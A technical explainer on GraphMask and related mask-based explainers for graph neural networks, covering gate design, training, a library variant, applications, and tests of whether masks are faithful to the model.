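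### The gate network and its two passes

GraphMask computes the logit of each gate from three vectors: the states of the two nodes before layer $k$ and the message itself. It joins them into one vector $q$ and applies a small network with one hidden layer:

$$q_{u,v}^{(k)} = \big[h_u^{(k-1)};\, h_v^{(k-1)};\, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big], \qquad \gamma_{u,v}^{(k)} = W_2^{(k)}\,\text{ReLU}\big(\text{LN}(W_1^{(k)} q_{u,v}^{(k)})\big)$$

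LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector's entries to a common mean and spread, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each layer of the GNN has its own matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. In the paper's appendix, the node states have index $k$ instead of $k-1$. Taken literally, this would let the gate network use states that already include the effect of the message, but according to the main text, GraphMask's gates may not use later information.

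GraphMask explains an input in two passes. The first runs the original GNN and stores all node states and messages, from which GraphMask computes the gates for every layer. The second runs the GNN again with the gates applied. At layer 1, it replaces the messages whose gates are closed, then aggregates as usual. This changes the node states, so the GNN computes new messages for layer 2, and the layer 2 gates act on those. All gate values come from the first pass, so closing a gate at layer 1 does not change the gate values at layer 2.

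The restriction on inputs limits which bonds in a molecule GraphMask can score separately. Suppose the starting vector of each atom in nitrobenzene records only its element. At layer 1, every message between two ring carbons has the same three input vectors, so all twelve messages (six bonds in two directions) get the same logit. If the GNN's prediction depends on one of them, GraphMask has to keep them all. By layer 2, the carbon next to the nitro group has received a message from the nitrogen, so its messages can get a different logit. PGExplainer reads final-layer vectors, so it can give these bonds different logits from the start. GraphMask's explanation will look less selective at layer 1, but the GNN's own vectors for the ring carbons are still identical at that point.

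For GNNs that aggregate by multiplying large matrices, building $q$ would mean computing a vector for every pair of nodes, connected or not. Schlichtkrull and colleagues developed a gate for this case that needs less computation. It multiplies transformed node states with each other, uses separate weights for each edge type and leaves out the message. They used this gate for question answering and the full version for role labeling. Molecules have few bonds, so the full version should be practical for them.

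### A tolerance instead of a penalty weight

GraphMask should close as many gates as possible while the prediction stays nearly the same. De Cao and colleagues write this down as an explicit constraint. In GraphMask's terms, with $f(\mathcal{G})$ for the original output and $f(\mathcal{G}_S)$ for the output with gates, it is

$$\min_{\pi, b} \sum_{\mathcal{G}} \#\{\text{open gates}\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(\mathcal{G})\,\|\,f(\mathcal{G}_S)\big] \le \beta \;\text{ for every } \mathcal{G}$$

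Here $\pi$ stands for the weights of the gate network, $D$ is a measure of how much two outputs differ, and $\beta$ is the tolerance. Demanding identical outputs would be hopeless, because even a minimal change to a message shifts the output of a smooth function slightly. Gradient descent cannot handle the constraint directly either, so both methods move it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

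$$\max_{\lambda}\; \min_{\pi, b}\; \sum_{\mathcal{G}} \Big( \#\{\text{open gates}\} + \lambda\,\big(D[f(\mathcal{G})\,\|\,f(\mathcal{G}_S)] - \beta\big) \Big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a difference in outputs, and it adjusts during training. While the outputs differ by less than $\beta$, the term in brackets is negative, so maximizing over $\lambda$ lowers $\lambda$, and the weaker penalty lets the gate network close more gates. Once the difference exceeds $\beta$, $\lambda$ rises until the gate network reopens some of them. Ideally, training settles where the difference is close to $\beta$.

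The strictness of a tolerance of 0.03 depends on $D$, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues choose to suit the model's output. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and a GNN gives nitrobenzene a 0.9 probability of being mutagenic, the gated GNN may return anything from about 0.81 to 0.96. For a less certain prediction, the same tolerance allows the predicted class to change, because going from 0.55 to 0.45 gives a divergence of only 0.02, so it is worth checking that the class is unchanged for each molecule.

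The constraint applies to every graph, but the objective has a single $\lambda$ for the whole dataset, so it controls only the total of $D$. That total can stay low even if one molecule has $D = 0.10$, as long as several others are at 0.01. Anyone relying on a particular explanation has to compute $D$ for that input.

PGExplainer's penalty weights, by contrast, stay fixed during training. The size weight of 0.05 that Luo and colleagues chose corresponds to a multiplier fixed at 20. An edge then stays only if removing it would raise the cross-entropy by more than 0.05. If removing each of ten edges would raise it by 0.04, all ten would be removed, and the cross-entropy would rise by 0.4 if the effects add up. In GraphMask, an increase on that scale across the dataset would raise the multiplier.

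A fixed weight also tends to need resetting for each dataset. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which runs PGExplainer on four knowledge graphs, uses size weights of 2, 5, 2 and 4 and entropy weights of 4, 2, 4 and 2. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that a tolerance of 0.03 performed well on all three of their tasks. That is a small sample, but one at least knows before training how much change in the prediction a tolerance allows, whereas a size weight of 2 or 5 gives little indication of this.

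### Gates that reach exactly zero

Hard gates and a count of open gates pose the same problem for gradient descent as the coin flips that PGExplainer avoids. REINFORCE can handle this by sampling gates at random and making the more successful outcomes more likely, but its gradient estimates are very noisy. De Cao and colleagues compared it with their relaxation on a small sentiment classifier, using sentences of up to 25 words for which they could find the best mask by exhaustive search. Without amortization, their relaxation found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE at similar sparsity.

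The relaxation in both DiffMask and GraphMask is the hard concrete distribution. It comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, who used it to prune the weights of a network during training. It starts with the binary concrete distribution that PGExplainer also uses, stretches it slightly beyond 0 and 1, and clips off what sticks out:

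$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s\,(r - l) + l, \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0, \bar{s})\big)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is the logit, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $l < 0$ and $r > 1$ are the ends of the stretched interval. Every value below 0 becomes exactly 0 and every value above 1 becomes exactly 1. Values in between remain possible, and they carry the gradient. The chance that a gate is open, meaning anything other than 0, has a simple formula:

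$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\gamma - \tau \log\frac{-l}{r}\right)$$

GraphMask uses a temperature of 1/3, and Louizos and colleagues illustrate the distribution with the ends −0.1 and 1.1. The logarithm of 0.1/1.1 is −2.40, and a third of that is −0.80, so the chance of an open gate is $\sigma(\gamma + 0.80)$. For a logit of 2 this is $\sigma(2.80) = 0.94$, and for a logit of −3 it is $\sigma(-2.20) = 0.10$. The full distribution for three logits is:

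| Logit $\gamma$ | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 | Chance of being open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| −3 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

PGExplainer would give an edge with a logit of −3 a weight of 0.18 at the median draw, even at its final temperature of 2. GraphMask removes that edge's message completely in 90% of draws, so the GNN regularly runs without it during training. Schlichtkrull and colleagues insist on exact zeros because any other value can leak information, and later layers could amplify a weak message.

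The stretching step is easy to get wrong when implementing the method from the paper, because the appendix prints it as $s \cdot (l - r) + r$, with $l$ and $r$ swapped. With $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, this reverses the gate, so a logit of 2 would leave it open with a probability of only 0.23, and a logit of −3 with a probability of 0.98.

GraphMask's objective sums each gate's probability of being open, so it penalizes an open gate equally however far it is open. A gate at 0.5 counts as one open gate, whereas the size penalty in common PGExplainer code counts it as half an edge. GraphMask's penalty therefore discourages half-open gates, and the method has no separate entropy penalty. In the experiments, the expected gate values ended up nearly binary.

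When clipping sets a gate to exactly 0 or 1, a small change in the logit does not change the gate, so the logit receives no gradient from the prediction, a drawback that Louizos and colleagues acknowledge. This happens in 92% of draws at a logit of −3 and in more than 99% at −6. If training mistakenly pushes a gate's logit very low, the gate will reopen only slowly, unless updates from similar edges elsewhere in the data move the shared network in the right direction.

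### The training recipe

Training starts with nearly all gates open. Schlichtkrull and colleagues add a bias of 2 to every logit and call this initial state essential for learning. An average MUTAG molecule has about 60 messages per layer, so a three-layer GNN needs about 180 gates. In the first pass, about 56 of them would close at random if the logits were near 0, but only about 10 do with the bias. Huang, Chandak and colleagues, whose drug-repurposing model appears below, use a bias of 3. They explain that random closures would otherwise change the prediction so much that training would mostly repair it rather than balance the two goals.

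Training then adds the gates one layer at a time, from the top down. For a three-layer GNN, it starts with gates at layer 3 only, adds those at layer 2 after a set number of iterations, and finally adds those at layer 1. Gates already added keep training. The best interval on the development data was one iteration for role labeling and three for question answering. "Iteration" presumably means a pass over the training data, because a single update would barely change a gate. The paper calls this schedule helpful but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that a gate at the bottom affects every layer above it, so its effect is easier to learn once the upper gates have stabilized.

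The gate network and the multiplier $\lambda$ need separate optimizers, since one minimizes the objective and the other maximizes it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the gates and baselines, and RMSProp with 0.01 for $\lambda$. They found separate optimizers necessary but don't describe what goes wrong without them. If $\lambda$ changed as slowly as the gate weights, it would probably adjust too late, after many gates had already closed. Each iteration takes at most twice as long as a training iteration of the GNN itself.

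### A library version that differs from the paper

Many users will meet GraphMask through a library, and PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer* implements a substantially different method. It uses the same bias, temperature and tolerance, with stretch limits of −0.2 and 1.2. But it trains new gates for each input it explains, which makes it a per-instance explainer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that a per-instance version was prone to hindsight bias on a synthetic task. The PyTorch Geometric code also averages the gates over all layers at the end, so the user gets one mask per graph and loses the information about layers.

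The multiplier cannot adapt there because the code recreates it at the same starting value in every training step, so the prediction loss always has a weight of about 1. At the default settings, closing all the gates of one layer lowers the penalty by up to 4.7, while a fall in the probability of the right class from 0.9 to 0.5 adds only about 0.6 to the loss. The default settings therefore favor closing gates even when this ruins the prediction.

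The code also passes every message through layer normalization and a ReLU before applying the gate, so the GNN's output changes even when all gates are open. It then rounds each gate up if it is above the midpoint between the layer's lowest and highest gates, and down otherwise. If every gate in a layer is fully open, the midpoint is 1 and no gate is above it, so the code as written returns zeros for the entire layer. Comparisons that use this class should describe it as PyTorch Geometric's variant, not as GraphMask.

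### Question answering on WikiHop

Schlichtkrull and colleagues first applied the amortized method to the three-layer question-answering GNN mentioned earlier. In the WikiHop dataset, each question comes with an average of about 14 documents and 20 candidate answers, and finding the right answer usually means combining facts from several documents. Each node in the graph is a mention of an entity. Besides the residual edges, the graph has three types of edge, which join two mentions if they have the same wording, appear in the same document, or refer to the same thing according to a coreference program.

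GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Just over half of the retained messages were in the bottom layer, the only layer where it kept coreference edges. In the whole dataset, 32.4% of coreference edges connect mentions with the same wording, but only 2.3% of the retained ones do. The GNN seems to use coreference where simple string matching fails. An earlier ablation test that removed these edges from the model had suggested that they add little.

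The share of retained edges that lie on a path from a mention of the question's entity rises from 11.8% in the bottom layer to 42.7% and then 73.8% in the layers above. These paths connect the question's entity to 72.1% of predicted answers and to 69.2% of candidates on average, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the GNN gathers evidence for the rival candidates too. An explainer that searched for the smallest subgraph supporting the known answer would probably miss this.

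### Semantic role labeling

The second application is semantic role labeling, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. In "The chemist heated the flask", the verb "heated" is the predicate, and a role labeler has to mark "the chemist" as the one who acts and "the flask" as the thing acted on. The graph is the sentence's grammatical tree, with messages passing in both directions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues analyzed two models on the English CoNLL-2009 data, which has 10,498 test predicates. One model combines a BiLSTM, which reads the sentence forwards and backwards, with a single GNN layer, while the other has two GNN layers and no BiLSTM.

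GraphMask kept 4% of the messages in the combined model, and F1, a score that balances missed and wrongly assigned roles, fell by 0.62 points. In the GNN alone, it kept 16%, and F1 fell by 0.79 points. It makes sense that the combined model needs fewer messages, because its BiLSTM can carry much of the same information along the sentence. Subject and object edges mattered most for verbs, and noun-modifier edges for nouns. Several frequent relations, including punctuation and coordination, were entirely unnecessary.

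These GNNs already multiply each message by a scalar gate of their own, but a low gate value evidently does not mean that the message is unimportant, so the gates do not directly provide an explanation. The gate values average 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Dropping the messages whose value is more than one standard deviation below the mean removes 42% of the edges and lowers F1 by 16.1%. GraphMask removes at least twice as many edges and lowers F1 by less than one point.

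To test whether the retained edges are really needed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped random portions of them:

| Edges in use | WikiHop accuracy | Roles, BiLSTM and GNN (F1) | Roles, GNN only (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edges, original model | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| All that GraphMask retained | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| 75% of those | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| 50% of those | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
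| 25% of those | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| None | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

On WikiHop, removing a quarter of the retained edges lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, about a quarter of the 13.4 points lost when all of them are removed. The GNN-only labeler loses a third of its total at the same step. The retained sets therefore contain few unnecessary edges. The test is weaker evidence that GraphMask chose the best edges, which would require a comparison with an equally large random sample of all the edges or with a rival explainer's selection. The last row gives the score when the GNN receives only baselines. On WikiHop, an accuracy of 58.6% shows that the mask preserved useful information only because this baseline score is lower, at 45.2%.

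### GraphMask outside language

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov released code for the synthetic task, question answering and role labeling, and their paper leaves other fields to future work. GraphMask appears to have no published applications to molecular graphs or materials.

The closest use is in drug repurposing, the search for new uses of approved drugs. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, trained a GNN called TxGNN on a medical knowledge graph whose nodes are drugs, diseases, genes and other medical concepts. Each drug is a single node, so the graph omits its atoms and bonds. They adapted GraphMask to show which chains of facts connect a drug to a disease. Their gate network takes the two nodes' messages as input instead of their states. Each relation type has its own baseline at each layer, and the squared difference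 between the two predicted probabilities replaces $D$.

The adapted explainer gave 14.9% of the edges a score above 0.5. Keeping only these edges lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, from 0.890 to just 0.886, while keeping only the other 85.1% lowered it to 0.628. This is a more demanding check than dropping edges at random, because it shows that the discarded edges cannot replace the retained ones even though there are almost six times as many.

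The review *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* notes that GraphMask originated in language tasks and objects that it assumes the same relevant depth for every input, while the paths that matter in pharmaceutical graphs vary in length. This objection seems to apply more to the GNN, which has a fixed number of layers, than to GraphMask, which can close all the upper gates for one input and leave them open for another. In the role-labeling experiments, the number of edges GraphMask retained on a path varied with the path's length.

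Applying GraphMask to a molecular GNN raises two issues that the language experiments leave open. Each bond has two messages per layer, one in each direction, and their gates can differ, so a drawing needs a rule for combining them. As with PGExplainer, a sparse mask is also not very informative if the GNN can recognize a mutagen from its atoms alone. One can check this quickly by running the GNN with every message replaced by its baseline before training the gates for long.

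## Checking whether the masks are faithful to the model

A mask can preserve a prediction perfectly and still misdescribe the model, because many sets of edges may lead to the same prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that an explainer shared across inputs is less likely to produce such a mask than one fitted to a single input. However, work on other amortized networks suggests that a shared network may produce worse masks than a separate search for each input would, or may pass on the answer through its choice of edges.

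### Counting colored edges

To test explainers against a known answer, Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a task from star graphs, in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each have one colored edge to a central node. Each example comes with a query of two colors, and the GNN has to predict whether the first color has more edges than the second. Their one-layer GNN sums the messages at the center and classifies every example correctly. It can only do this by taking account of all the edges of both colors, so the correct explanation consists of exactly those edges. Precision is the percentage of a method's retained edges that are correct, recall is the percentage of correct edges that it retains, and F1 combines the two:

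| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted per input | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortized | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges whose removal leaves the prediction unchanged. The information bottleneck method mixes random noise into the messages and learns how much noise each message can tolerate. Integrated gradients increases each message from zero to full strength and adds up the output's sensitivity to it along the way. For methods that return scores, the experimenters chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data.

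Suppose a star graph has four red, three blue and two green edges, and the query is whether red edges outnumber blue ones. The GNN predicts yes. It still predicts yes if we delete everything except one red edge, because one is more than zero. Erasure search therefore keeps a single edge, chosen arbitrarily from the four red ones. Measured against the seven red and blue edges, this gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/7. If the query is whether blue edges outnumber red ones, the GNN predicts no. It makes the same prediction for an empty graph, so the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction has no edges.

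Both masks are examples of hindsight bias. Matching the original prediction is a weak constraint here, because exactly half of the star's 512 subgraphs have more red edges than blue ones.

Amortized GraphMask can't reach the one-edge solution. Every node in this GNN starts with a vector that encodes only the query, and each message depends only on the query and the edge's color. The gate network therefore receives the same inputs for all red edges and gives them the same logit, so it can only keep or drop each color as a whole. If it kept only red, the GNN would answer yes on every star with a red edge, including those with more blue edges than red. If it kept only blue, or neither, the GNN would always answer no. The gate network has to keep both colors to preserve the predictions across the training data.

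Two things are at work in this argument, the shared parameters and the ban on look-ahead, which is access to information that the GNN computes after the message in question. One can work out by hand the smallest solution that each combination allows:

| Explainer | Kept if red outnumbers blue | Kept otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One graph, a free gate for every edge | one red edge | nothing |
| One graph, gates depend only on query and color | all red edges | nothing |
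| Shared, with access to the prediction | all red edges | nothing |
| Shared, without look-ahead | all red and blue edges | all red and blue edges |

Both safeguards are needed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the two together "amortisation", which makes it easy to credit parameter sharing with the whole effect. Their GraphMask experiment compares only the first and last of these designs.

The information bottleneck method, as adapted for this comparison, also shares its parameters across examples and gives its gates the same inputs as GraphMask's. Its F1 is only 52.6, possibly because of its soft gates and training loss. Integrated gradients treats each example separately but still reaches 90.8, because it doesn't search for a small subset. Most of its remaining errors seem to come from the threshold, since its scores vary with the number of edges in the star. The low scores of GNNExplainer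 and erasure search therefore come from looking for the smallest sufficient set, not just from explaining one example at a time.

### Different questions about the same prediction

The one-edge mask is a correct answer to the question of how little the GNN needs to say yes. It becomes misleading when a reader takes it for a list of the edges that the GNN consulted. For the star with four red, three blue and two green edges, different questions have different answers:

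| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of edges that still gives yes? | any one red edge |
| Which edges would change the answer if deleted alone? | the four red edges |
| Which edges have a color that can affect the answer to this query? | the red and blue edges |
| Which messages does the GNN add up? | all nine |

Erasure search, GNNExplainer and per-input GraphMask look for a small sufficient set of edges. Amortized GraphMask looks for the messages that a general rule must keep when it can't use the outcome, here those on all edges of the two relevant colors. Integrated gradients measures how sensitive the output is to each edge, which gives a yes-or-no answer only after someone chooses a threshold. Even "consulted" is ambiguous, because the GNN adds the green messages to its sum and then discards their contribution.

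A toxicologist who wants to know whether a nitro group is enough to trigger a warning needs a sufficient set. If the toxicologist suspects that protective groups offset harmful ones in the GNN's prediction, a mask closer to GraphMask's is more useful, because a small sufficient set would leave out the protective groups, just as the one-edge mask leaves out blue.

The star-graph task also suits amortized GraphMask unusually well. Whether an edge is relevant depends only on the query and the edge's color, and the gate network receives both. In molecules, relevance can depend on atoms far away. Suppose a GNN treats nitro groups as harmful unless the molecule also contains an acid group several bonds away. At layer 1, the messages inside the nitro group are the same with or without the acid, so GraphMask has to keep them in both kinds of molecule, even though they make no difference to the prediction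 when the acid is present.

The experiment is good evidence that hindsight bias is real and that a shared explainer can avoid it. But it uses one synthetic task and a one-layer GNN, so we can't tell from it how often the bias occurs on real graphs or whether amortization usually removes it.

### Layers in the question-answering model

WikiHop has no known correct explanation, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues compare how each method divides importance among the GNN's three layers with the GNN's accuracy after they remove a whole layer. The percentages are shares of the retained edges for the two GraphMask versions and shares of the total score for the other methods. The 8.6% for the middle layer is 100% minus the shares of the other two layers.

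| Layer | GraphMask, amortized | GraphMask, per input | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Accuracy without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 51.6% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 33.1 |
| Middle | 28.8% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 33.0% | 41.6 |
| Top | 19.6% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 55.7% | 52.0 |

Removing the bottom layer lowers the full model's accuracy of 59.0 by about 26 points, and removing the top layer lowers it by 7, but almost all the edges that per-input GraphMask keeps are in the top layer. Most of the GNNExplainer masks the researchers inspected kept only top-layer edges pointing to the predicted answer. Opening the gates into one candidate and closing the others makes that candidate stand out, regardless of what the documents contain about it. The choice of gates in such a mask therefore carries much of the information about the answer.

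The accuracy figures are a rough measure, however, because damage in the bottom layer passes through two more layers, while damage in the top layer goes straight to the output. Some of the bottom layer's 26 points may also come from the deletion itself, as noted earlier. Replacing one layer's messages at a time with baselines would be fairer.

A concentration in the top layer doesn't prove hindsight bias either. Integrated gradients also favors the top layer, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain this differently. While the method increases the messages' strength, the half-open upper layers weaken any signal from below, so it underestimates edges whose information must pass through many layers. The case against GNNExplainer is stronger because inspection of its masks points to a specific cause. For per-input GraphMask, a share of 0.4% in a layer whose removal lowers the score by 26 points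 is hard to defend even if the true drop is only half as large.

### The amortization gap

A shared network uses the same weights to produce masks for thousands of graphs, and for some graphs a separate search would find a better mask. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this kind of loss in models that describe each image by a few hidden variables. An encoder network estimates a probability distribution over these variables in one pass. The amortization gap is how much the training objective would improve if the encoder's estimate were replaced by the best distribution of the same form for that image. The approximation gap is the loss that remains after this replacement because the chosen form of distribution is too simple.

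With the simpler of two distributions that Cremer and colleagues tried, the amortization gap made up 1.34 of the total gap of 2.77 nats (a unit of log-probability) on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 4.22 of 7.28 on Fashion-MNIST, and 37.47 of 52.22 on a simplified version of CIFAR-10. Its share of the total rose from about half to almost three quarters as the images became harder to model. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap to 1.11 nats on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

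PGExplainer has counterparts to both gaps. Independent edge probabilities can't express "one nitro group or the other", which is a limit of the form of distribution. The shared network may also give worse probabilities than this form allows. For a graph $G$, the amortization gap is

$$\Delta(G) = J\big(G, \omega_\Psi(G)\big) - \min_{\omega} J(G, \omega)$$

where $J$ is the prediction loss plus penalties for that one graph, $\omega_\Psi(G)$ are the logits from the shared network, and $\omega$ is any list of logits for the same edges. One can estimate it as follows:

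1. Run the shared network on the graph and copy its logits.
2. Treat the copied logits as free numbers and optimize them for this graph alone, with the same loss, penalty weights and final temperature as in training.
3. Compute $J$ before and after with the same random draws, so that sampling noise doesn't look like an improvement.
4. Repeat this for a sample of training graphs and a sample of new ones. A large gap on both suggests that the network is too small or undertrained, and a gap only on new graphs suggests that it has overfitted.

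*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) mentions starting from the shared network's output as a way to reduce the gap. Cremer and colleagues instead started each search from a neutral distribution. It is sensible to try both and keep the result with the lower $J$, especially for GraphMask, where a firmly closed gate reopens only slowly. For GraphMask, one should also hold the baselines and the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed, or the measurement will mix several kinds of improvement. Since either search can stop at a poor solution, the result is a lower limit on the true gap.

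A large gap between the amortized and per-input masks isn't necessarily bad. In the star with nine edges, amortized GraphMask keeps seven edges and a per-input search keeps one, and both give the same prediction. Closing this gap of six edges would turn a correct explanation into a misleading one. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) makes a similar case for autoencoders, where limiting the capacity of the shared network can prevent overfitting. The parallel is partial because the decoder trains alongside the shared network, while a GNN under explanation stays frozen.

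It therefore helps to record separately how much of the improvement comes from the prediction loss and how much from the penalties. In the earlier nitrobenzene example, the cross-entropy can fall by at most 0.12, while the size penalty and the average entropy penalty total 0.86. Most of the possible improvement would come from shrinking the mask and pushing its values toward 0 or 1, which is little evidence of faithfulness. If the prediction loss falls while the number of edges stays the same, the shared network has probably missed something. If only the number of edges falls, hindsight bias is a likely explanation.

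*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* compares explainers fairly directly on a frozen GNN. The GNN flags suspicious messages in a social network, and each explainer may keep 20% of the surrounding edges. The score, called characterization, is high when the prediction holds with the explanation alone and fails without it. Optimizing a mask for each input scored 0.383, and the amortized explainer scored 0.286. The amortized result had a standard deviation of 0.078 across three training runs, so the difference counts as a tie under the study's two-standard-deviation rule. A simple gradient method, which needs no training, scored 0.340.

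A simpler amortized version, closer to PGExplainer, was trained only to preserve the prediction. It scored 0.209, against 0.201 for random edges. This is a poor result for this kind of training, but it comes from one detector and one dataset. Per-input optimization also has an advantage in the comparison, because it tunes each mask for something close to the score itself.

### Masks that encode the prediction

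The WikiHop masks that pointed to the answer came from per-input searches. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) found a related problem in amortized explainers that train a selector and a predictor together. The selector receives the whole input and chooses a few features, and the predictor has to classify the input from those features alone. With images of handwritten digits, a single pixel per image could be enough to pass on the class, through its position rather than its brightness. The selector might choose a pixel in one corner for every 3 and in another corner for every 8, and the predictor can learn this code.

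The paper's test for this, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor that is trained on random selections of pixels and so has no chance to learn the code. It should do little better than guessing when given only the same single pixels. Joint training can also hide features that control which others matter. If a model uses feature B when A is present and C when it is absent, the selector can check A itself and pass on only B or C. The explanation then omits A, even though A determines which feature the model uses.

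Freezing the GNN partly prevents this, since the GNN can't learn a new code while the explainer trains. The GNN also still does its own branching, so if the mask removes a group that controls the prediction, the GNN will usually respond as if the group were absent, and the prediction may change. But the explainer trains on gradients that pass through the GNN, so it can still learn masks that happen to produce the desired class. The star-graph GNN already has such a code, in which one red edge means yes and an empty graph means no. A GNN for molecules may label any graph without bonds harmless, and an explainer can then preserve every "harmless" prediction by removing all the bonds.

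Some of these masks work only because they give the GNN out-of-distribution inputs, to which its response is more or less accidental. *Have We Learned to Explain?* trains its separate predictor on partial inputs for this reason. One could do the same for graphs by training a second GNN to predict the first one's output from randomly masked graphs. Given a single red edge and eight hidden ones, this second GNN couldn't determine whether red outnumbers blue, so the one-edge mask would score badly. However, the score would then measure how much the retained edges reveal about the first GNN's prediction, and the second GNN may use those edges differently from the first.

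A good EVAL-X score does not rule out encoding either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built text explanations that deliberately encode the label by choosing the words most strongly associated with it. EVAL-X did not flag them at any length from 10 to 100 tokens. Explanations from a second method, which trains imitations of the EVAL-X predictor and has them vote on the words, went undetected from 50 tokens upwards.

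### What the final layer gives away

An explainer can only encode a prediction if its inputs contain information about it, and PGExplainer's inputs contain a lot of it. For node tasks, its MLP receives the same final vector that the GNN's classifier uses, so it could in principle learn to compute the prediction too. For whole-graph tasks, the final vectors of two atoms contain only part of the evidence, but in a small molecule with three rounds of message passing, they may be enough to guess the class.

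In the star graph, PGExplainer as published would give every edge the same score, because its MLP doesn't receive edge colors and the outer nodes, which get no messages, all have the same vector. If we added the color to its inputs, the MLP could distinguish red from blue. But the central node's final vector reflects the sum of all the messages, so the MLP could also compute the answer from it, then keep only the red edges when the answer is yes and remove every edge when it is no. This is the shared explainer with look-ahead in the second table of this section, and its masks always omit the blue edges.

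PGExplainer may not encode the GNN's prediction in its masks in practice, because its soft masks rarely remove an edge completely during training, which makes an empty graph harder to use as a code. One could test for this by training a second PGExplainer on vectors from an earlier layer and comparing the masks. One could also train a small classifier to guess the GNN's prediction from the sorted mask values alone. If the classifier succeeded, that would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, because a mutagenic prediction may really depend on more bonds than a harmless one.

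GraphMask doesn't allow look-ahead, which makes this kind of encoding much harder but also means that it keeps some messages that turn out not to matter. For an auditor who wants to know what a GNN might take into account, these extra edges are a smaller problem than the encoding. A chemist who wants the few bonds that decided one prediction may accept look-ahead if the mask passes some tests.

### Checks to run on a trained explainer

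A faithfulness check should test the mask the reader will see. This means thresholding the soft values, removing the rejected edges completely and recording how often the GNN's predicted class stays the same. According to the anomaly-detection study, a weak size penalty can leave the soft mask at an average of about 0.5, although the evaluation keeps only 20% of the edges. Penalizing the squared difference between the mask's average and the intended share of edges improved the study's results.

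Every score needs a comparison with random masks of the same size. In experiments on nine real-world datasets, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, found that random edges did as well as established explainers on faithfulness, and sometimes better. Their measure applies the mask for a node $u$ to a set $\mathcal{K}$ that contains $u$ and slightly altered copies of it:

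$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \big\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f\big(t(E_u, G_{u'})\big) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $f$ is the GNN, $G_{u'}$ is the part of the graph that affects $u'$, and $t$ applies the explanation $E_u$ to it. Lower values mean a more faithful explanation. The altered copies make the test sensitive to hindsight bias. If one of the four red edges in our star turns blue, the GNN's answer changes to no. The correct seven-edge mask also gives no, but the one-edge mask still gives yes in three cases out of four. Agarwal and colleagues also prove an upper limit on this measure for GraphMask. The limit depends on the GNN's weights and on how much the mask changes the neighbors' vectors, not on how the mask was obtained, so it doesn't show whether amortization helps.

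Dropping random portions of the retained edges, as in the GraphMask experiments described earlier, shows whether a mask contains unnecessary edges but can't reveal missing ones. The one-edge mask passes this test because removing its only edge changes the answer to no.

To check whether a mask has left out important edges, one can delete random subsets of the edges it rejects from the full graph. If the rejected edges don't matter, the prediction should never change. With the seven-edge mask it never does, because only green edges can be deleted. With the one-edge mask, the prediction stays the same when all the rejected edges are deleted together, but it changes in 34% of cases when each is deleted with probability 1/2. For molecules, replacing the messages with baselines is better than deleting them.

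Another test is to randomize the GNN's weights and see whether the masks change. The usual version, which keeps the trained explainer, is misleading for amortized explainers. In the anomaly-detection study, the edge rankings from before and after randomization still had a correlation of 0.27, which the study attributes to the explainer's trained weights. It is better to retrain the explainer from scratch on the randomized GNN. If the new masks still highlight nitro groups as strongly as before, they probably reflect the input atoms more than anything the original GNN learned. Some similarity is normal, because even a random GNN gives different vectors to atoms in different surroundings.

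The comparison with per-input optimization is best done last, on perhaps a hundred graphs, because the deletion test helps to interpret it. If the optimized masks preserve the prediction better at the same size and also do better under random deletions, the shared network is the weak point, and a larger network or longer training may help. If the optimized masks' only advantage is their smaller size and they fail the deletion test more often, the extra edges in the shared network's masks probably matter to the prediction.

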